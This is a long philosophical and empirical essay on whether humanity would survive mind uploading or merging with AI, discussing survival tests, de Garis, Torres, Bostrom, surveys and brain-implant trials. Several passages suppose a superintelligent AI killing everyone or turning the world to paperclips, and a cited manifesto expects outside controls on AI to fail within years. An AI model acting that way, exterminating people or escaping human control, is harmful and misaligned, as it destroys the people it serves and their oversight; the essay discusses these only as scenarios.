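The survival of each person and the survival of humanity are separate questions. If psychological continuity is enough for a person to survive, everyone alive could upload at the same time, destroying their brains, without anyone dying, even though no member of *Homo sapiens* would be left.

Suppose instead that the biological theorists are right about identity and everyone uploads except 40,000 people who refuse. Nearly 8 billion people would have died, but the species could survive. Estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to survive long term range from 150 to 40,000 people, according to the philosopher Émile Torres in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025).

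History also shows that humanity's survival is a separate question from the survival of individual people, since humanity still exists although everyone alive in 1850 has died. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, and that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. So even a proof that uploading preserves people would not show that humanity would survive if everyone uploaded.

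### Four tests of human survival

People who agree that humanity should survive may want opposite things. In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, points out that Thiel immediately added that he wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Whether humanity would survive such changes depends on what counts as humanity surviving.

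The simplest test is biological, under which humanity survives as long as *Homo sapiens* does. Torres thinks most people have this test in mind, and in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023) they urge anyone who values the species to be wary of looser definitions. They call the permanent disappearance of the species terminal extinction.

Defining humanity as the species *Homo sapiens* has strange implications. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The victims still belong to *Homo sapiens*, but they have no complex language, art or science, and many people would say humanity had ended.

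The species test also goes wrong in the other direction. Over a few million years, ordinary evolution could turn humans into a different species, with people dying only in the usual ways. Torres calls this phyletic extinction. By the species test, humanity would have ended just as it would if an asteroid killed everyone, but it is hard to see whom the gradual change would harm.

Under a second test, unbroken descent is enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. His definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who argue for giving great weight to the far future, use "human" for our species and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status,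 even nonbiological ones. This test is attractive because biologists draw species boundaries for their own purposes, and a descendant of another species could still carry on whatever made human life worth having.

The hardest case for this test is a superintelligent AI that kills us all. Torres notes that on Bostrom's definition humanity would live on in that AI, because it would be intelligent and would come from Earth. Greaves and MacAskill's version excludes a machine without moral status. But if the AI had feelings and plans of its own, and counted as our descendant, it would count as humanity under their version too.

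Torres also distinguishes final extinction from normative extinction. Final extinction happens when our species disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when it leaves successors who lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres gives the example of an AI that kills everyone and then does nothing except make paperclips. That would be terminal and normative extinction, but not final extinction, because the AI is a successor.

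Bostrom can call this outcome a catastrophe under the second half of his definition, because a universe of paperclips is not a desirable development. He then has to say which developments are desirable, and the answer has little to do with descent.

Under the third test, humanity survives if the people do. De Garis's Cyborgs rely on this test, and so does Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Torres quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman wrote that humans can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. The reason for this test is that the most obvious evil of extinction is what it does to the people who go through it.

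Keeping every promise to living people could still leave no humans alive. If everyone now living had a long, happy life and chose not to have children, no one would lose anything they wanted, but humanity would be gone in a century or so. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable, though the argument doesn't require so strong a view.

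The last test is whether values, culture or ways of life continue. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is partly to want it to last. In a passage that Torres quotes, Scheffler lists what would disappear with us, including beautiful singing, intimate friendship, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. Finneron-Burns considers a related definition on which humanity consists of human abilities, achievements and relationships. She points out that humanity could then continue without any humans.

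If the test of humanity's survival is whether its ways of life continue, humanity would count as surviving even if machines learned our songs, jokes and moral ideas from recordings, wiped us out by accident, and kept everything going with real feeling. Survival in this sense would be of little value to the people who died. The test also needs to specify how much change it allows. A farmer from the year 1000 would recognise few of his ways of life in modern Tokyo, yet nobody thinks that humanity died out in between.

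### De Garis's altered baby

De Garis raises the same problem with a single child. In his example, a mother adds computing matter the size of a grain of sugar to her newborn's brain. The baby looks the same, but only about one part in 10¹² of its mind still thinks human thoughts, so de Garis considers the child in effect dead, replaced by an artilect that looks like it. He compares an artilect trying to communicate with a human to a human trying to communicate with a rock, so the mother could hardly expect to get to know the artilect.

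(His own assumptions about hardware make the human share even smaller. A grain of sugar contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms. At the switching speed he assumes for a handheld artilect, they would perform 5 × 10³⁴ operations a second, which makes the human share one part in 5 × 10¹⁸.)

The argument assumes, without any defense from de Garis, that a person survives only while their brain does a substantial share of the computing in their head. This test gives the wrong answer in two cases. First, suppose the grain spends all its time forecasting the weather and never sends the brain a signal. The human share of the computing is still one part in 10¹², but the child is unharmed. Second, suppose an injury destroys 1% of an adult's brain, in a place that matters for memory and character. All the remaining computation is human, yet the family may feel that they have lost the person they knew.

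De Garis could reply that his grain perceives, remembers and decides, and does so much of this that the brain no longer makes any difference. If surgeons could remove the brain and the altered child would carry on exactly as before, it would be fair to say that nothing of the original baby was in control.

This is a much better argument, but it is about influence, and more computing power need not mean more influence. Small groups of cells in the hypothalamus make us hungry, and a far larger part of the brain works out how to get food. A grain designed to serve the child's wants might do a trillion times as much thinking as the brain and still leave the child in charge. But nobody knows how to build such a grain, and a newborn wants little beyond milk, warmth and company.

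Ordinary growing up also poses a problem for de Garis's argument. Almost nothing that a 40-year-old remembers, believes or plans was present in their mind at birth. If a person survived only while most of their thoughts came from the original mind, nobody would survive from infancy to adulthood.

One difference is that growing up takes about two decades and the child's own experience drives it, whereas the grain might take over in a night. But engineers could slow the grain down. A 10¹²-fold increase takes about 40 doublings, so a grain that doubled the child's capacity every six months would take 20 years to reach full power. No single doubling would look like a death, just as no single operation on Dave did.

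The outcome is also different, because children usually become adults much like their parents, while this child becomes something no human has ever been, even if the grain works slowly. But this difference shows only that the child will not have a human life, which is a different loss from dying. A parent could have good reason to refuse to impose that loss without thinking of it as murder.

De Garis's choice of a baby also matters, because a newborn has so little psychology to lose that a psychological theorist would struggle to say what the grain had destroyed. A 30-year-old who received the same grain overnight would risk far more but, unlike the baby, could agree to it.

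The altered baby passes the species test because it has ordinary human genes. It could later have children with an unaltered person, and those children would be born without any grain. If every mother did the same thing, *Homo sapiens* would continue by the biologist's definition. De Garis must therefore be horrified because the baby fails one of the other tests.

### What humanity would lose by becoming something else

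Derek Parfit thought that the difference between a war killing everyone and a war killing 99% of people was much greater than the difference between the 99% war and peace, because only the war killing everyone would destroy the whole future. Whether universal merging would also destroy it depends on what makes the future valuable.

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) contrasts two answers to why we should keep humanity going. The first is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. Someone who holds this view should probably welcome uploading, because if the digital lives were happy, losing *Homo sapiens* would barely reduce the total. Torres reports an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth over 10 million years, and estimates by later writers that the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ digital people in every century.

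The second answer is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the fitting response is to sustain it. This view counters the argument from large numbers because a person who cherishes humanity need not trade it for happier successors, just as someone who cherishes a cathedral does not knock it down because an architect has promised a better one.

But the same person would let masons replace worn stones, and supporters of gradual merging can argue that they are proposing similar repairs. A conscious upload could also have all the qualities that Frick, in a passage Finneron-Burns quotes, finds special in humanity, including complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music and a sense of history.

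Finneron-Burns thinks humanity is more like a forest than a monument, since a forest lasts only if new trees replace the dead ones. A forest can change from oak to pine over several centuries and remain a forest. But if its owner replaced each fallen tree with a solar panel, the forest would eventually be gone, even if the panels made better use of the light. Conscious uploads that remembered where they came from would have a good claim to continue humanity, as the pines continue the forest, but uploads without experiences would only replace it, as the panels do.

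Frick imagines humans living as a series of separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that any other had existed. He says the species would survive but much of what we mean by humanity would not. By that standard, uploads who knew and cared about human history could preserve more of humanity than biological people who had forgotten that history.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues against radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond what is now possible. He defends species-relativism, the view that experiences which members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. For example, a father delights in his daughter's first steps partly because he knows that walking is hard for her, but a mind that could design a walking body in a millisecond might find nothing to enjoy in them. Agar can grant that such a mind would have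 wonderful experiences of its own, but he thinks this gives us little reason to give up ours. His objection does not depend on humanity having value for its own sake.

Bostrom makes the opposite case in his 2008 essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He calls a being posthuman if at least one of its general capacities (for healthy life, thinking or feeling) greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. By this definition, an otherwise ordinary woman who stayed healthy until she was 300 would be posthuman, and she would still belong to *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be extremely good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for people like us.

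In passages that Torres quotes, Bostrom describes human nature as a "half-baked beginning" and says that permanently ruling out any transformation of it might be an existential catastrophe. So if the Terrans won and also banned enhancement forever, the result could, in Bostrom's view, be the kind of disaster they think they are preventing.

Bostrom's title compares becoming posthuman to growing up, and the comparison is strong. A five-year-old can't see why anyone would rather read a novel than eat sweets, but that is no reason to stay five. However, the five-year-old lives among adults who were once children and can vouch for the change, while nobody can yet vouch for posthuman life.

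Elsewhere Bostrom borrows a test from the philosopher David Lewis, under which something is valuable for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it. But you might need a posthuman mind to be fully acquainted with posthuman pleasures, in which case you would already have made the change by the time you could apply the test.

Who is right seems to depend on the size of the steps. Someone who has gained 20 healthy years and a better memory can explain what it is like to friends, who can understand and decide for themselves. A chain of such steps might lead a long way, with people choosing each one on good evidence. Agar's worry is much more serious for anyone who makes the whole change at once, because they would give up goods they understand for goods they do not.

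### An implant, a faithful upload and a rewritten upload

Suppose a woman receives an implant that improves her memory and leaves her brain intact. Years later, technicians upload her faithfully and destroy the brain. The upload is conscious, and over the next decade it rewrites itself 500 times to become faster and smarter.

| Test | With the implant | Faithful upload | After 500 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
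| Species | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Descent | Passes | Passes | Passes, though Greaves and MacAskill would require moral status |
| Continuity of persons | Passes | Passes on psychological theories, fails on biological ones | Fails on biological theories, a matter of degree on psychological ones |
| Values and ways of life | Passes | Mostly passes at first | Depends on what the rewrites keep |

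The implant poses no problem as long as it doesn't change her character. The faithful upload is harder to classify. On its first day it loves the same people and laughs at the same jokes as she did, but without a body it can't dance or have children biologically. It would need substitutes for these parts of life, such as a simulated body, and people may disagree about whether the substitutes count.

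Small changes to the rewritten upload would add up. Suppose each rewrite preserves 99% of the original woman's remaining memories and traits. After 100 rewrites, about 37% would be left, and after 500, or roughly one a week for ten years, less than 1%. These figures assume that the losses are random. An upload could protect what it cared about most, such as love for its sister, but that would take deliberate effort, and the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that competition would leave nothing human in such minds.

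Descent is the only test that all three pass, but a machine that killed everyone would also pass Bostrom's version of it. Supporters of merging who rely on descent alone have not explained how merging differs from the outcome that Terrans fear. They also need to show that people or their values would survive, and by those tests an upload's claim to be humanity surviving weakens the more it changes to keep up with synthetic AI.

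### Torres's case against merging

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that supporting the merger idea is a way of supporting human extinction. AI successionists want to hand the world to machines designed from scratch. Torres thinks journalists who write about them overlook a larger group in Silicon Valley, who don't want such machines to displace them but do want transformed versions of themselves to take over. In Torres's view, the two groups disagree only about which successors should replace our species.

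Torres divides the programme into two steps. People first create or become a new posthuman species, and that species then replaces humanity. Some supporters accept the first step but reject the second, a position Torres calls the coexistence view and considers totally implausible. Torres argues that once posthumans ran the world, biological humans would be useless to them in science, politics and the economy but would still use up finite resources. Torres sees no reason to expect posthumans to keep them for long.

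In a July 2026 article, Torres adds that uploads would have no bodies, would never age, and could share memories until individuals merged into a hive mind. Torres concludes that uploads would be a new species, and doubts that the billionaires promoting the idea would let everyone else take part.

Uploading alone would not create a hive mind, because a faithful upload has no more access to other people's memories than the original person had. A hive mind would take further changes, which people could refuse. Becoming posthuman also need not mean becoming a new species, as Bostrom's example of a healthy 300-year-old shows.

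The best answer to Torres, however, comes from their own ethics. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people think both can be bad. Others hold what Torres calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. Torres accepts a qualified version of the equivalence view, on which nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children and the species disappeared.

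Suppose that everyone freely chose to upload, and that the procedure was painless and preserved them. *Homo sapiens* would still disappear, but without even the ordinary deaths of the childless world. If extinction through childlessness is not bad, it is hard to see how this extinction could be. Calling merger "pro-extinctionist" may be accurate if humanity means the species, but on Torres's own principles that is not a reason to oppose it.

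Torres has a partial reply, because they also sympathize with a view they call humanism, on which Being Extinct can involve a loss of its own. Their stronger reply is that no real merger would be so harmless, because some people would refuse to merge and those who merged would push them aside.

The argument about resources is therefore important, but it is weaker than it seems. Torres says their opponents want a future powered by Dyson swarms, vast collections of satellites that would capture the Sun's light. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of that light, so beings who had the rest could leave the planet to biological humans and give up very little. People already support elderly parents and protect wilderness without asking for anything in return.

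On the other hand, humans could easily have spared the gorillas, but have driven them close to extinction. Many people each took a little forest or a few animals without planning that result, and no one was strong enough to stop them. The ease of sparing the unmerged would protect them only if somebody among the merged enforced the arrangement.

Consent is the more serious problem. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) says that of the approximately 8.3 billion people on Earth, approximately 8.3 billion do not want superintelligent AI or any other digital posthumans to take over. The figure is rhetorical, and someone who doesn't want uploads to rule may still want an implant. But if even a large minority would refuse to merge, the universal and voluntary merger that answers Torres so well is impossible. Some people would leave the species while others stayed behind in a world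 they no longer controlled.

Even a unanimous choice to merge would cover only the people who made it. If merged people went on having children, they would have to decide what kind of mind each child should have, as the mother in de Garis's example did. Parents who left a child unaltered would also be choosing for it, and the child might grow up unable to follow what anyone around it was saying.

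## Surveys of philosophers, neuroscientists and the public

A merger that is both universal and voluntary needs nearly everyone to agree to it. Surveys can give a rough idea of whether people would agree, and can show how much experts disagree about uploading. They cannot settle whether a person survives uploading, because an upload might have no experiences even if every philosopher believed the person had survived.

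### Who would want a brain chip?

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) asked US adults about brain implants that would let people process information faster and more accurately. It found that 78% would not want one and 20% would. While 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, 13% thought it would be good and 31% were unsure. Given a choice of two statements, 63% picked the one calling the chips "meddling with nature", and 35% picked the one saying that humans always try to better themselves and this is no different.

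Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported for *Fortune* that six in ten Americans would consider a brain chip they could turn off. But Pew had asked its 10,260 respondents whether an off switch would make widespread use of the chips more acceptable. The 59% who said yes include any respondents who would still oppose the chips, but less strongly.

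When Pew asked 4,726 adults a similar question in 2016, about two-thirds did not want a chip for a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information". The wording changed between the two surveys, so the rise to 78% may not reflect a change of mind, but nothing suggests that people were getting used to the idea. In the 2016 survey, 69% were worried about brain chips and 34% were enthusiastic (people could be both) (UPI, 2016). Editing babies' genes worried 68%, but 49% were enthusiastic. That question was about preventing disease, so it doesn't measure how many parents would want a cleverer child.

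People support brain chips much more for medical use than for enhancement. In the 2022 survey, 77% favoured using them to help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured using them to treat age-related mental decline. Only 25% favoured chips that let people search the internet by thought, and 42% opposed them. If chips spread at all, they will probably spread through hospitals first, and it may then be hard to keep treatment separate from enhancement. A chip that gave a 75-year-old the memory they had at 40 might also improve the memory of a healthy 40-year-old.

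Six in ten respondents thought that if chips became widespread, most people would feel pressure to get one. So the 78% figure poorly predicts how many would still refuse once their colleagues had chips. But people who gave in to that pressure would not have given the free consent that a good answer to Torres requires.

The fifth who were keen would presumably get the chips first, which supports de Garis's objection that people will change at different rates. Refusal would also follow an existing religious divide. Among highly religious Americans, 81% saw the chips as meddling with nature, compared with half of those with low religious commitment. Of all respondents, 57% expected chips to widen the gap between rich and poor, while 10% expected them to narrow it.

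### Uploading, hybrids and "merging with AI"

In 2023, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, ran two Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys with a total of about 2,270 US adults. Among respondents, 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers, 71% supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and 72% supported a ban on "robot-human hybrids".

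These figures call for some caution because the pollsters defined none of the terms. One person may have pictured a film cyborg and another an advanced hearing aid. More people would ban enhanced humans than oppose uploading, which is odd because uploading changes a person far more. Some respondents may agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In the same survey, 71% supported government regulation to slow AI down, but when the pollsters asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed it. Those add up to 108%, so about 8% of people would apparently have agreed either way.

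The choice of sample matters about as much. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the 2024 AIMS questions from 1,099 people in nationally representative panels and 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that many researchers use to recruit participants. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. A ban on sentient AI had 66% support in the representative sample and 57% on Prolific. An error of about ten points would still leave a majority of Americans in 2023 in favour of banning enhanced humans, but it might not leave a majority against uploading.

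John Zogby Strategies, a US polling firm, asked likely voters more directly about merging. It presented merger as a prediction by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, and 67% preferred to remain human and "not merge with AI". Another 18% thought merging would bring "new heights of prosperity", though a voter could easily hold both views. The poll also asked whether microchip implants would bring totalitarian control, so the context of the merger question was not neutral.

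### Who approves of uploading?

The Finnish researcher Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues studied who finds uploading morally acceptable. According to Neuroscience News' *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain*, people with more exposure to science fiction viewed it more favourably, as did people who were troubled by death and disapproved of suicide. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to disapprove, which surprised the researchers because uploading has no obvious connection with sex.

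The group later surveyed 1,007 people about their religious beliefs and how strongly they felt that their lives mattered. Those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to approve.

These are all correlations. Science fiction may make people warm to uploading, or people who already like the idea may read more science fiction. Moral approval also differs from willingness, since someone might think uploading acceptable for others but refuse it themselves. Still, if attitudes depend this much on religion, disgust and fear of death, a successful demonstration of uploading might persuade fewer people than engineers hope. Someone who thinks the soul goes elsewhere at death, for example, has little reason to take an upload's childhood memories as evidence that the person survived.

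### De Garis's show of hands

For years, de Garis has ended his talks by asking the audience whether they feel that humanity should build artilects, "these godlike massively intelligent machines", despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe humanity out. The vote usually splits between 60/40 and 40/60.

His ballot offers only yes or no, so it doesn't measure support for merger, although he expects Cyborgs to form one of the main political camps. Cyborgs in the audience might vote yes because they want artilects to exist and hope to become artilects themselves, or no because they want people to become artilects but don't want anyone to build separate ones.

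The votes are also weak evidence about the public. De Garis gives no audience sizes, and his audiences are unlikely to be typical, since they came to a lecture on godlike machines and voted just after hearing an enthusiast for them describe the danger. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% of Americans supported banning AI that is smarter than humans, well above the Terran share in his votes.

De Garis thinks the even split will make the war he predicts more bitter. But he also says that most people are, like him, highly ambivalent, awed by what artilects could be and horrified by the prospect of war. A yes-or-no vote could split evenly because most voters are ambivalent or because they are firmly committed to opposing sides, and the result doesn't show which. A third option would be most likely to attract ambivalent voters.

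### What philosophers think

In late 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, invited 7,685 professional philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Another question was about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a copy elsewhere out of new matter. The table counts everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it.

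| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 1,017 |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% | 1,576 |

Philosophers who chose survival on one question usually chose it on the other. Among the 806 counted for both, the correlation was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Few other pairs of answers in the survey were as strongly correlated.

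Of the philosophers surveyed, 40% said a teletransporter kills the traveller and 54% said uploading kills the person. The traveller who steps out of a teletransporter has a living brain, so the philosophers who think the traveller has died must be objecting to copying or to the break in the traveller's existence, not to silicon. This objection probably accounts for most of the opposition to uploading, and doubts about computers for a smaller part.

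About 44% of philosophers favoured a psychological theory of personal identity, which usually implies that a conscious upload with the right memories is the same person. Only 27.5% said that uploading is survival, so if the samples are comparable, at least 16% hold the theory without drawing that conclusion. Many of them may doubt that the upload would be conscious. Two-thirds of philosophers said that Searle's Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, while 27% rejected the idea.

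PhilPapers required a random sixth of participants to answer the uploading question and made it optional for the rest, which could have biased the results toward volunteers' views. But the random sixth gave nearly the same answers, so any such bias was small. A more serious problem is that the question did not specify a method of uploading. Philosophers who, like Chalmers, trust gradual replacement more than slicing and scanning had no simple way to say so.

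Agar argued that someone deciding whether to upload should take seriously the chance that informed people who disagree with them are right. Of the 830 philosophers who picked a side, 279 chose survival, so a person who deferred to them completely would put the chance of surviving at about 34%. In Agar's wager, where a long biological life is worth 100, an uploaded life would then have to be worth almost 300 to justify the risk.

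However, the share of philosophers who chose an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. Philosophers read the same books and argue with the same thought experiments, so 551 votes for "death" are much weaker evidence than 551 independent discoveries would be. The survey shows that anyone who is certain about uploading, in either direction, disagrees with many people who have thought about such questions professionally.

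### What neuroscientists think

Neuroscientists are better placed to judge whether anyone could build a faithful emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference.

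Most of the questions concerned a laboratory animal's brain preserved with chemicals and then cooled, a method called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation that keeps the brain's structure but stops its activity. Respondents had to assume that the procedure had gone perfectly. Their median estimate was a 41% probability that the brain "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories".

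Respondents disagreed sharply, with answers clustered around 10% and 75% rather than around the median. The memory specialists gave a lower median estimate than the others, 30% against 50%, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. Respondents tended to assume that their colleagues would give estimates similar to their own.

Among respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mostly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. They disagreed more about how much finer detail someone would need to read out a memory. 46% agreed and 32% disagreed that a static snapshot of a whole brain, down to its individual molecules, would in theory be enough to read out one specific memory.

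The median estimate of the probability that a whole brain emulation could reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if scientists had only the preserved brain and general recordings from other members of the species. It rose to 62% if they also had recordings of that animal's own brain cells. This is a reason for people who hope to be uploaded to have their brains recorded while they are alive.

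The estimates are not very consistent with each other. Emulating a whole brain should need far more information than decoding a few memories, yet the medians were nearly the same, at 40% and 41%. The median respondent was also 90% confident that someone would emulate a human brain by 2200, which is hard to reconcile with a 62% chance that emulation is possible even with excellent data. These look like rough impressions rather than careful calculations. Response rates were low, at 12% for the memory specialists and 7% for the others, and people who find emulation interesting may have been more likely to reply.

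Doctors seem more sceptical, though they answered a different question. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* describes a follow-up survey of 334 US doctors about preserving dying patients. Gizmodo reported that 27.9% of them thought it plausible or very plausible that cryonic preservation could lead to some form of revival.

### Experts and the public compared

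The 54% of philosophers who call uploading death and the 59% of Americans who oppose it were answering different questions, so the similar figures don't show that the two groups agree. Someone can think that uploading preserves people and oppose it because only the rich would get it, or think that it kills them and still let adults choose it. The two groups may differ more on genetic engineering. In the PhilPapers survey, 64% of philosophers called human genetic engineering permissible, while most of the public was worried about editing babies even to prevent disease. These questions also differ, since people can worry about something they would allow.

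Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked the public and a group of experts the same questions about AI's effect on human capacities, such as deep thinking and the ability to act independently. In July 2025 the public was more worried than the experts about several of these capacities. The experts were not a random sample, and the questions were not about merging with AI, but the result suggests that supporters of merging should not expect the public to share the outlook of people who work on the technology.

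Forecasts place uploading well after superhuman AI, which is a problem for anyone relying on uploading to keep up with AI. The median neuroscientist gave even odds of a human emulation by about 2125. In a 2023 survey cited by the Sentience Institute, 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The public expects superhuman AI much sooner. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years.

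If the researchers' dates are right, superhuman machines will exist for almost 80 years before the first human upload. The neuroscientists may be too pessimistic, especially if AI speeds up their field, but relying on superhuman AI for that would raise the same problem as Kurzweil's timetable.

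## Trials and measurements of brain implants and genetic enhancement

Enhancement could start long before uploading because it doesn't require emulating a brain. Surgeons already implant electrodes in human brains, and clinics already sell genetic tests that rank embryos by predicted intelligence. The merger position depends on these methods greatly improving biological minds before machines get too far ahead.

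### What Musk and Altman want from merging

Elon Musk founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that its long-term purpose is a fast interface that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". He says "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. The company's trials so far involve people with paralysis or other serious neurological conditions, but Contrary Research reports that it plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe.

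Sam Altman uses "merge" more loosely. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, which contains the "bootloader" remark, he wrote that the merge had already started because phones and social media steer what people do and feel. He thought it might continue through electrodes in the brain or through everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He called a merge probably our best-case scenario because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, which is nearly the same as the Cyborgs' political argument. But a person who befriends a chatbot still has a human-level mind, so only the electrodes could lead to what the Cyborgs want.

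Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 as a research laboratory without a product, with about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. The company says it wants to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. It hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes inserted into brain tissue, which would matter a great deal to healthy customers if it worked.

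In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, Pugnet (2026) argues that keyboards and screens cannot keep humans in charge of ever more capable AI. He expects outside controls on AI to hold for only a few years, and says that people must connect their minds to AI before it becomes too powerful to steer.

### How an implant reads the brain

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief voltage spike that an electrode can detect if it is very close. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, describes how Neuralink places electrodes near neurons. Surgeons set a small implant into the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain. Software then translates the neurons' activity into commands for a computer.

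The software, called a decoder, has to learn which spike patterns go with which intended movements. If one neuron fires 40 times a second when a patient tries to move their hand right and 10 times when they try to move it left, a rate of 38 suggests right. Single neurons are noisy, so the decoder combines signals from many of them and updates its estimate many times a second. Researchers calibrate it by asking the patient to attempt set movements, then adjusting the weight on each neuron until the decoder's estimates match those movements. This works in paralysed people because the brain's movement areas still become active when they try to move.

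In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), participants tried to move their fingers as if they were typing on an ordinary keyboard. The decoder estimated which key each movement was aimed at, and a language model based on five-word sequences then corrected the sentence. Thirty sentences were enough to calibrate the decoder. Some of the accuracy comes from the language model correcting errors, as a phone's autocorrect does, and not from the patient's brain signals.

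The decoder identifies which key the patient is aiming for, but it does not read thoughts in general, such as why the patient chose the word.

### Results in patients

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial called LINK (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial gathers the evidence of safety and effectiveness that a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. LINK may enrol people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. According to Silverman, more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work so far, and the company has not said how many LINK will enrol. The British trial had seven participants when UCLH Biomedical Research Centre published *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

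Neuralink reported its fastest results in January 2026, when it had 21 participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits a second that able-bodied people reach with a mouse, one of them within a week. Participants had also typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Correctly clicking a target square on a grid of about a thousand conveys about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. One correct click a second is about 10 bits a second, with a deduction for mistakes. The score depends heavily on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 to 6 bits a second for an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 for Brainfingers, an interface that needs no surgery. So Neuralink's patients have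 probably come close to mouse speed, but researchers would have to give them and healthy people the same test to show that the patients are faster.

The typing study had two participants, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%, and both participants used the device where they lived. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* adds that the participant with ALS, who could not speak, typed more slowly than the other, who could.

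Implants that decode attempted speech can be faster. A Stanford team's implant reached 62 words a minute in 2023, but it got about 24% of words wrong with a large vocabulary. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS had used an implant to hold conversations at about 32 words a minute, with 2.5% of words decoded incorrectly. According to Neurotech Reports, the Davis researchers later produced a voice directly from his brain activity as he tried to speak. Listeners could make out nearly 60% of the words.

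The table converts these speeds into bits using Zheng and Meister's assumptions of five characters per word and one bit per character. It does not adjust for errors.

| Method | Words a minute | Errors | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 6% of characters | 1.5 |
| Attempted typing, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% of words | 1.8 |
| Attempted speech, Davis, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% of words | 2.7 |
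| Neuralink typing, 2026 | 40 | Not given | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 24% of words | 5.2 |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 | – | 11.7 |
| Advanced typist, no implant | 120 | – | 10 |
| Recommended pace for a narrator | 160 | – | 13.3 |

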